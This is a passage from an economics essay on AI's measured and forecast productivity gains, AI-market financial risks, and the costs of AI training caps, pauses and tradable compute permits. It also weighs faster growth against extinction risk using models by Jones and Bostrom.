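Studies of individual workers often find much bigger effects. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support staff as their employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, staff solved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most, and the most experienced hardly gained at all.

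AI's effect on programmers has been harder to measure. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein (2025), at the research organisation METR, gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks from their own software projects and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the results pointed towards a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would help most. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was unreliable and probably too low.

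The gains are smaller across whole companies. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting and teaching. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, and the records showed no effect on pay or hours larger than about 2%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, but the executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

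Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) give a more positive estimate in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*: adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%. Firms that adopt AI tend to be better run already. To separate the effect of AI from that of good management, the researchers matched over 12,000 European firms with similar American ones, whose use of AI the European firms' managers could not have influenced.

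All of this evidence predates the systems on sale in late 2026, and a study of AI can be two model generations behind by the time it is published. It is decent evidence that earlier AI had modest effects on whole firms, but much weaker evidence of what current systems will do once companies have learned to use them.

### Why the gains might come late

Electricity took a long time to raise productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) describes how factory owners first used electric motors to replace a central steam engine and left the rest of the factory alone. A steam-powered factory had to stack its machines close to one long rotating shaft. With a small motor on every machine, owners could build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required new buildings and retrained staff, and the big gains in manufacturing came only in the 1920s,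 some 40 years after the first power stations.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled the idea in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose 100 people at a firm make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to reorganising its work around AI, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls 10%, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as a product. Two years later the reorganisation is done and all 100 people make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen 28% from its low, but the true improvement is 15%. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that uncounted investment of this kind in computers and software had left the official measure of American productivity almost 16% too low by 2017.

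The argument is plausible for AI, since a company can't get much out of a capable system until it has changed who does what. Its weakness is that during the dip, a technology that will raise productivity later looks just like one that never will, so weak productivity figures in 2026 can neither refute nor support the optimists. The delay might well be shorter this time, because firms can start using AI over their existing internet connections.

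### The lowest forecast, step by step

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known cautious forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He starts from a standard result in economics called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs in the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same resources. The total gain is therefore the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on them. He fills in the numbers like this:

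1. AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, weighted by pay.
2. It will be worth using AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all work.
3. On those tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs in the affected industries, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Acemoglu first estimates that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He lowers this to 0.53% because some future uses will involve harder tasks than the ones researchers have tested. Including the extra investment that AI would encourage, he expects GDP to be about 1% higher after ten years.

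The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are debatable. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where companies often had to build a custom system for each job. A general chatbot costs far less to apply to a new task. The 27% averages two experiments, one on writing tasks and one on customer support, both using tools from 2023 or earlier. The result would be 2.9% if companies used AI for all of the exposed 20% of work, and 5.7% if the saving on labour also doubled.

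Acemoglu also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries made with AI, because he did not expect them to matter much within ten years. This is probably his most important assumption, and it looks like his weakest given how capable AI has become since he wrote.

### The middle of the range

Other forecasters use much the same formula with larger numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put a range of published estimates into the formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), at Anthropic, had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI. The average saving was about 80%, which would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth if everyone used AI that way for the next decade. Anthropic later cut this to between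 1.0 and 1.2 points to allow for tasks that Claude gets wrong. The company has an interest in a high figure, and the conversations don't include the time people spend checking Claude's answers.

Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani (2023) expect AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for ten years once adoption is widespread. They assume that AI could take over about a quarter of current work and that most displaced workers find other productive jobs. Filippucci and colleagues (2025), at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimate 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain. Their range depends mainly on how fast firms adopt AI, which they base on earlier technologies such as computers and mobile phones. They also account for growth being held back as AI makes software or banking cheaper and people spend a growing share of their money on things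 like care and restaurants, where AI helps less and productivity rises slowly.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035, which is closer to Acemoglu's estimate. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update*, suggests AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to world growth each year, depending on how quickly countries adopt it and how well prepared they are.

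### If AI does the research

In all of those forecasts, AI makes existing work cheaper and the gains eventually run out. The outcome can be very different if AI also does the research that produces new technology, including better AI.

Economists often write the growth rate of technology as research effort divided by a measure of how hard new ideas are to find:

growth rate of technology = S / A^β

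Here S is research effort, A is the present level of technology, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With human researchers, S grows slowly, because the population does. If AI does the research, better technology means more and better researchers, so S can rise in step with A. The growth rate is then A divided by A^β, which rises as technology advances if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1.

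If β is 0.8 and technology takes one year to double, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Technology would become infinite in under eight years in the model, so some limit outside the model must take over first. If β is 1.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so growth does not accelerate.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. At 3, better technology alone can't keep growth accelerating. Models of explosive growth add another loop, in which machines also build more machines, so that research effort grows faster than technology does. In GATE (2025), one such model by the research group Epoch AI, companies spend on chips, the chips let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. With its standard settings, growth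 rises far above any on record even before AI can do every job. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for growth of around 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. They found it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought nobody should be confident either way.

The main objection is that tasks AI can't speed up limit how fast the whole process can go. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and AI eliminates nine of those years, but the last year is a clinical trial that can't go faster. Development is then ten times as fast, and further progress in AI makes no difference. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research, and fitted it to the history of automation in the United States. In the model, growth accelerates, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040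 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

The table converts the forecasts to extra output after about ten years. For forecasts of a yearly gain in productivity, the conversion assumes that output rises by the same amount.

| Forecast | Extra output after about ten years | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1% | Companies use AI for under 5% of work |
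| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | Gradual adoption |
| IMF | 1% to 8% (world) | Speed of adoption, countries' readiness |
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% (by 2040) | AI does research, but slow tasks hold it back |
| OECD | 4% to 14% | Speed of adoption |
| Goldman Sachs | 16%, counted from widespread adoption | AI takes over a quarter of work, and displaced workers find new jobs |
| Explosive growth | Economy about 14 times as large | AI does nearly all work, with no lasting bottleneck |

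The estimates up to Goldman Sachs's differ mostly over how much work AI will take over and how soon. The much higher estimate in the last row rests on a different assumption, that hardly any essential task will stay slow. We can't yet test that assumption with productivity figures, because AI has not automated enough of the economy to reveal the bottlenecks.

Even the lowest forecast is large compared with the expected cost of phasing out CFCs. Acemoglu's forecast of 1% of GDP is more than 30 times the share of world output that the National Academies expected the phase-out to cost each year. But that 1% is the gain over having no AI at all, and most proposed limits would preserve a good part of it.

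### Are investors paying too much?

Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, list an AI-driven fall in markets among the IMF's three main concerns. They are particularly worried about circular financing, in which one AI company invests in another that promises to buy its products. In 14 such deals since 2023, companies received about $300 billion in investment and $650 billion in loans, and promised $1.4 trillion of future purchases in return. If one of the buyers gets into trouble, its suppliers lose the sales and the value of their investment.

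The Bank of England has a similar concern about debt. It expects the big cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds issued by financially sound companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also thinks the boom is supporting world growth. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that its governor, Andrew Bailey, sees a danger even if profits only arrive later than investors expect. A company that borrowed to build a data centre has to pay interest while it waits for those profits.

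Historical comparisons are also worrying. Technology companies' share of the S&P 500 is well above its level in the dotcom bubble of around 2000, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026). Bianco compared his AI group with earlier booms and found that only nineteenth-century railways had made up a larger share of the market.

The biggest companies, however, are making large profits. At $5 trillion, Nvidia is worth about 19 times its yearly profit at the October rate. In 2000, Cisco, which sold the equipment for the internet boom, traded at more than 100 times its yearly profit. Nvidia's price looks reasonable if its profits last, but those profits come from its customers' investment spending, some of which is borrowed. Anthropic is a riskier investment. At its first closing price it was worth about 26 times its yearly sales, so buyers were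 paying almost entirely for growth that hadn't happened yet. It is hard to say whether the market as a whole is too high, and the official warnings describe the effects of a fall without predicting one. The IMF estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points.

Even if AI companies are overvalued, that would be little evidence of how much AI benefits the public. Many investors lost their money on railways and internet companies, but the public still got the railways and the internet. A share price reflects the profit that a company's owners expect to keep, and inventors usually keep very little of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that American innovators had kept about 2% of that value, with nearly all the rest going to consumers through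 lower prices and better products. If AI is similar, its benefit to the public could be many times what share prices suggest.

Share prices can also overstate the benefit. If an AI company takes customers from an older software firm, its shareholders gain partly at the expense of the other firm's shareholders. Share prices also don't reflect harm to outsiders unless investors expect the company to pay for it, so a serious risk of catastrophe could have little effect on them.

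Interest rates may be a better guide to how much growth investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that people who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, as do people who expect to be dead. If enough investors held either belief, inflation-adjusted interest rates would rise sharply. Government borrowing costs did rise in 2026, but Vamvakidis and Wu attribute this to energy prices, worries about public debt and, in some countries, stronger growth than expected. So investors seem to expect AI to be very profitable for a few companies, without expecting it to make the whole economy grow at 30% a year.

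## What would different limits on AI forgo?

Few people propose removing AI altogether. Most proposals would stop one activity, such as training more capable models, so society would lose only the benefits that depend on that activity.

| Limit | What stops | What continues | What arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on most uses | Nearly all of AI's benefits | Exempted uses, older software | Everything, if the ban ends |
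| Cap on training | Gains that need more capable general models | Use of existing models, and new products built on them | Better models, if the cap ends |
| Delay of fixed length | The same gains, for a set time | The same as under a cap | Better models, by roughly the length of the delay |
| Tradable cap on computing power | Uses worth less than the price of a permit | Uses worth more than that | Whatever progress the cap slows |

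A delay ends on a known date, whereas a cap lasts until governments agree that some condition holds. Finke points out that it is unclear what that condition should be. Without one, nobody can say in advance how much a cap will forgo.

### Banning most uses

A ban on use is the closest match to the CFC phase-out, because it takes away a product that people already have. People would have to rely on human work and older software instead. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that cost-effective use of AI in selected workplace tasks could be worth $2.52 trillion a year worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). That is about 2% of world output. The estimate is of potential rather than realized value, and it excludes other workplace tasks and AI use outside work.

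A ban on using AI would also end most training, since few companies would pay to develop a system they couldn't sell. The proposals below are all much less restrictive.

### Capping training: the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a training cap is the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while building a model, and sets these thresholds:

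- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data for review and use only approved methods.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs at close to 10^27 FLOP, about a thousand times the cap. With today's methods, a new general model trained under the cap would be worse than the ones people already use. MIRI's researchers set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year.

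Existing models could keep running. Companies could still own AI chips and use them to sell AI services, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Companies could also improve their products without changing the model, for example by writing better prompts. Factories could go on making AI chips, though the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, could limit how many. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and some of these could exceed the cap under supervision.

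Approving medium-sized training runs could take longer than the thresholds suggest. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, allowed a run to go ahead if the international agency hadn't replied within 30 days and hadn't asked for more time. The November draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either government could hold up a company in the other country.

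The draft also restricts research on better training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. Over a long period these restrictions might forgo more than the training cap does, because better chips and algorithms also make existing models cheaper to run. In McKinsey's estimate, if AI were 30% more expensive, the value of using it would fall by a third, from $2.52 trillion to $1.67 trillion a year. If price changes matter that much, giving up years of falling prices would be a serious loss. MIRI's researchers hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic for chip manufacturing, since they also say that some of the same processes are used to make smartphone chips.

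They acknowledge that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but don't quantify either. They expect a halt that could last decades. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the members would review the agreement every three years, and a country could leave with 12 months' notice.

How much the draft agreement would forgo also depends on how capable AI is when it starts. The August 2025 draft let people use existing models fairly freely, on the grounds that those models did not obviously do enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. According to the draft, if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies were asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research,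 according to the think tank IFP. A version written today might well need tighter rules on use, and would then forgo more than the 2025 version.

### How much could existing models still deliver?

The growth forgone under a training cap depends mostly on how much growth existing models could still produce, and the evidence on this is thin. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, sets out the right thought experiment, which asks how much growth would be lost after one year, or after five, if training stopped but people could still fine-tune the latest models a little, build better software around them and reorganise companies to use them. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this.

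The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* claims that stopping AI would mean "shutting off the source of nearly all growth". A commenter replies that if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing AI to things like robotics. The history of electricity gives the commenter some support, since much of the gain came from rebuilding factories around motors that already existed. But 5% a year is very high for adaptation alone, and the gains from adaptation would eventually run out.

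A cap would also free up chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that spends 50% of its computing power on developing more capable models, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Gan considers what happens when frontier development is finished and its 50% becomes available, but the same arithmetic applies to a cap. If all of it went to serving customers, their share would rise from 45% to 95%. Gan assumes that the value of the service to customers grows with the square root of the computing power used to provide it, so the service would be worth about 45% more even though the models were no better.

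The increase could be larger, because one frontier lab spent at least 73% of its computing money on uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. It could also be much smaller, because some chips and buildings suit training better than serving customers, and because MIRI's draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips to stop companies from secretly using them for training.

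### What a one-year delay would cost

World output was $111.3 trillion in 2025, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which cites the World Bank. Combined growth and inflation of 5% would raise it to about $117 trillion in 2026, so $120 trillion is a reasonable round figure.

Suppose AI adds one percentage point to growth every year. A one-year delay removes that point once. If the world never makes up the lost growth, output in every later year is about 1% lower than it would have been, a loss of $1.2 trillion a year. If AI adds 0.1 points, the loss is $0.12 trillion a year, and if it adds 5 points, the loss is $6 trillion a year.

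Existing models would still deliver some of the gain during the delay. The table reduces the loss accordingly.

| AI's addition to yearly growth | Existing models deliver none of it | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $0.12 trillion | $0.10 trillion | $0.06 trillion | $0.02 trillion |
| 1 point | $1.2 trillion | $0.96 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.24 trillion |
| 5 points | $6 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

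These are losses in each later year, at the present size of the world economy. The calculation assumes that AI's contribution to growth is the same every year, that the delay works fully and ends on time, and that there is no financial panic. It also leaves out any harm the delay prevents. The percentages for existing models are guesses.

The two guesses are probably related. If AI adds only 0.1 points to growth, it is mainly making existing work a little cheaper, and current models could do most of that. Adding 5 points probably requires AI to do a lot of original research, which may need more capable systems. So the more believable combinations run from the top right of the table, about $24 billion a year, to the bottom left, several trillion. The low end is 0.02% of world output, slightly less than the share that the CFC phase-out was expected to take. Some forecasters think AI could add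 even more to growth, as much as 30 percentage points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). At that rate, a one-year delay would cost $36 trillion in each later year if existing models delivered none of the gain.

A cap that lasted for decades would cost far more than a one-year delay. If AI would have added one percentage point a year to growth and existing models delivered half of that, output after 20 years would be about 9.5% lower, or $11 trillion a year at the world economy's current size. The loss may be even larger, because existing models would add less to growth as companies ran out of new ways to use them.

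### Could the world catch up afterwards?

The assumption that the loss is never made up is a strong one. If the loss of $1.2 trillion a year shrank steadily to zero over ten years, it would total about $6 trillion. If it stayed at $1.2 trillion a year, the total would reach $6 trillion in five years and keep growing.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows why an AI company might partly catch up. In its model, the company needs a certain amount of accumulated research to reach each milestone. If the supply of chips keeps growing during a pause, the company restarts with more computing power than it had before, and reaches later milestones faster. The dates follow this equation:

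e^(γ·t₁) = e^(γ·t₀) + e^(γ·z) × (e^(γ·d) − 1)

Here the company would reach a milestone at time t₀ without the pause and at t₁ with it. The pause starts at time z and lasts for d, and research capacity grows at rate γ (gamma).

If capacity doubles every year, as in Gan's main scenario, and a one-year pause starts immediately, the equation becomes 2^t₁ = 2^t₀ + 1, with time in years. A milestone due in one year arrives after 1.58 years, seven months late, while one due in three years arrives only two months late. On these assumptions, a single pause would have little lasting effect on the level of technology.

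The catch-up depends on chip production continuing during the pause. MIRI's draft would allow limits on chip production, partly because a country with a large stockpile could race to superintelligence as soon as it left the agreement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a similar warning from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, that unused computing power could make development very fast once an agreement ends. So the delay that costs the economy least could end in a dangerous rush, and limiting chip production to prevent the rush would make the losses last longer.

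### Tradable permits

MIRI's cap treats all general-purpose training above the threshold alike, however valuable it is. A tradable cap is meant to preserve the most valuable uses by making developers pay for a limited number of permits. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes one for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total computing power for these runs, auction permits, and let developers trade them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing.

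For example, suppose a regulator sells 150 permits and two companies each want to train a model using 100 units of computing. Company A has good safeguards, so it needs only half a permit per unit, or 50 permits. Company B has poor ones, so it needs one and a half permits per unit, or 150 permits. A expects its model to earn $600 million, so it would pay up to $12 million a permit. B expects to earn $900 million but would pay at most $6 million a permit. A therefore gets its 50 permits, and B can buy the remaining 100, enough for two thirds of its planned run. If every unit needed one permit, B would outbid A.

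The permit price is partly a transfer, like the higher price of scarce CFCs. Companies pay the regulator at auction, and Christoph suggests spending the money on audits and safety work in countries that lack them. The economic loss is the value of the training that doesn't happen.

One weakness is that companies bid according to their own expected profit, not the public benefit. A company hoping to dominate the world economy with superintelligence might outbid every medical project. Christoph's risk weights are meant to correct for this, but they work only if evaluators can judge a model's danger before the company trains it. MIRI's researchers believe nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, so they propose limiting computing instead. Christoph acknowledges other problems, such as developers splitting up training runs to stay below the threshold. A cap can also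 be too loose to matter. The European Union gave out too many permits when it started trading carbon emissions in 2005, and prices crashed until regulators tightened the limit.

Bornstein and Bedi propose nearly the opposite system. Their permits cover the computing that companies use to run AI for customers, and leave training alone. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, and they think a limit on training would harm research. In their model, a company chooses how much computing to use by weighing better results against cost. Without permits it uses

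x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

where a is the cost of a unit of computing and k describes how quickly extra computing improves the results. With permits at a price b, the a in the formula becomes a + b. If k is 1 and the permit price equals the cost of computing, use falls by 29%.

The model covers what companies gain and pay, but not what users lose when there is less AI to use. The system would also be a poor way to limit frontier AI, because it restricts the services that provide today's benefits while letting companies keep training more capable models. It limits how much electricity each calculation takes, and may not cap total computing, since a company's free allowance rises with the amount of computing it uses.

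### Would investment collapse anyway?

A narrow cap might protect existing AI services and still cause a crash, because investors have paid for profits they expect from future models. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई शेयरों में गिरावट* (2026) reports that calls to slow AI had sent shares down around the world. Investors were not put off for long, and two months later they valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. But a binding limit would shock them much more than a speech did.

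Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what a pause would forgo. The closest is *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), a blog post by an investor worried about his own shares. He imagines a two-year pause from 2028, enforced by an international agency, that cuts training spending by 90% and slows progress to a fifth of its normal speed. He predicts the S&P 500 would immediately fall by 27.8%, or $20 trillion, and would still be down 17.6% a year later. Frontier AI companies would lose 69% of their value and chip companies 56%.

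The results depend surprisingly little on how narrow or how short the pause is. If only a quarter of AI's near-term value requires new training runs, the market still falls by 22%. A one-year pause causes almost the same fall as a two-year one, partly because the investor assumes that regulation would then halve AI's normal rate of progress.

He calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary, and several look extreme. He assumes that without a pause, AI revenue would reach $200 trillion in 2040, well above the world's output today. The model also produces an $840 trillion loss in the AI sector's market value, although the entire stock market in the model is worth only $72 trillion. So the 27.8% is best treated as one investor's guess, and it measures lost market value rather than forgone benefit.

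In reply to the fear of a crash, the economist Justin Wolfers argues that all the money invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of economic growth (*What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, 2026). The research firm Capital Economics thinks that a fall in AI investment would slow the American economy but probably not cause a recession, as long as demand for AI services holds up (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). It expects suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more. A training cap would leave the demand for AI services largely intact, and the data centres would still be there to meet it.

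These replies are less convincing if share prices fall as far as the blog post predicts. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) cites an estimate that gains in stock-market wealth produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumer spending in 2025. As a rough rule, people might cut spending by 3 cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If Americans owned all the shares, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, which is about 2% of the American economy and enough to cause a recession. Governments could reduce the shock by announcing a limit well in advance and tightening it gradually, as they did with CFCs, though a slow start would allow more of the training they want to stop.

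### Medicine and science

A cap might also forgo treatments and discoveries that only more capable AI could produce. Supporters of a cap reply that it can exempt narrow systems, which do one kind of task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow such systems in biology and medicine even during a long global moratorium, and would permit more activities as researchers came to understand AI better. MIRI's draft encourages research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis and new materials, provided the research doesn't make AI more capable in general.

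Exemptions would protect a lot of useful work, but not all of it. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins would be easy to exempt, but it would be harder to exempt a general system that reads the literature in every field, forms hypotheses and plans experiments, because the same abilities could help it design better AI. If the biggest medical gains come from general systems like that, the exemptions would not protect them. Nobody yet knows what share of the gains depends on such systems.

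Catching up later also helps less in medicine than in the rest of the economy. If a one-year pause makes a cure arrive two months late, economic output may soon recover, but the cure will come too late for people who die in those two months. But where clinical trials are the bottleneck, a short delay in AI might not delay the cure at all.

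## Does a larger benefit justify accepting more risk?

A limit that costs trillions of dollars or delays a cure can still be worthwhile if it prevents something worse. The worst harm people want to prevent from AI is human extinction, and a few economists have tried to weigh that risk against faster growth. In their models, a larger benefit usually justifies accepting more risk, but much less extra risk than one might expect unless the benefit includes longer lives.

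### Growth against extinction

The best-known model is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In its simplest version, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption stays the same. The only decision is how long to run AI.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore costs a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is equivalent to 6% of consumption. It brings a 10% gain, so it's worth having. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop when it is worth ten times consumption, because a 1% risk then costs as much as the 10% gain. The general rule is to stop when

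v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, g is the growth AI brings and δ (delta) is the yearly risk.

How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose first that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility. Then v(c) = 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, or when consumption is 55 times today's level. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. On this assumption, it is right to accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards.

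Now suppose extra consumption loses its value faster, so that well-being is 7 − 1/c. An average American today scores 6, and no amount of wealth can take anyone above 7. In that case, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, an extra year of AI brings a loss worth 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%. At that risk, nobody should start under either assumption. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration and stresses how much the answer changes between them.

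### The most risk worth taking

In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, the economy grows at 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. The table shows his results for 10% growth and for unlimited wealth, plus results for two smaller gains calculated with his formula. The columns use different values of γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Log utility is the case where γ is 1, and 7 − 1/c is a case where γ is 2.

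| What AI delivers | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 extra point of yearly growth | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 extra points | 25% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 8 extra points (10% growth) | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

When γ is 2, multiplying AI's contribution to growth by eight roughly triples the acceptable risk, and infinite wealth raises it by only another two percentage points. AI's economic promise is therefore a weaker argument against limits than it sounds. This argument is much stronger if γ is near 1, but at exactly 1, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses higher values of γ.

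These figures compare having AI with never having it. A limit might instead leave existing models in use. If those models carry no risk of extinction and deliver half of the one percentage point that AI would add to growth, the highest risk worth taking to get the other half is 0.7%, compared with 1.5% for the full point.

Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think the risk of extinction is worse. And it leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include that option and, after correcting a coding error, found that a pause was best in some cases.

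### The people who die while progress waits

In the last row of the table, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2. Almost all of this comes from the longer lives, since the figure would still be 26% with no extra growth. In the model, extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, but an extra year of life keeps its value and directly offsets the risk of dying early.

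In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for building superintelligence quickly, mainly because he thinks the larger benefit justifies accepting more risk. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might be able to cure. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

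His first calculation is very short. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building superintelligence lengthens the average life if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

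Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the danger. A year's wait exposes the average person to about a 2.5% chance of dying from something else. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait of over nine years. The best wait can also become much longer if people care less about the distant future. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, counting each future year of life as worth 3% less than the one before changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

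Bostrom's practical advice is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most from studying the real system. MIRI's draft would stop development much earlier. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could become permanent or move the work to less cooperative countries.

The 97% figure is much less persuasive than the general point about deaths. It depends on averaging, and the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. It also counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but for many people those generations are the main reason to worry about extinction. Self-interest can also be a reason to oppose speed. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people have the most to gain from speed, but Haggstrom,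 who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and his *Full Speed Ahead* calls this kind of acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The case for speed also assumes that only superintelligence can deliver the medical gains. Bostrom agrees that if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without it, waiting much longer to build it could be best. The exemptions for medical AI in proposed treaties therefore matter a great deal, because the more medical progress they allow, the fewer people would die as a result of a limit.

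### How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

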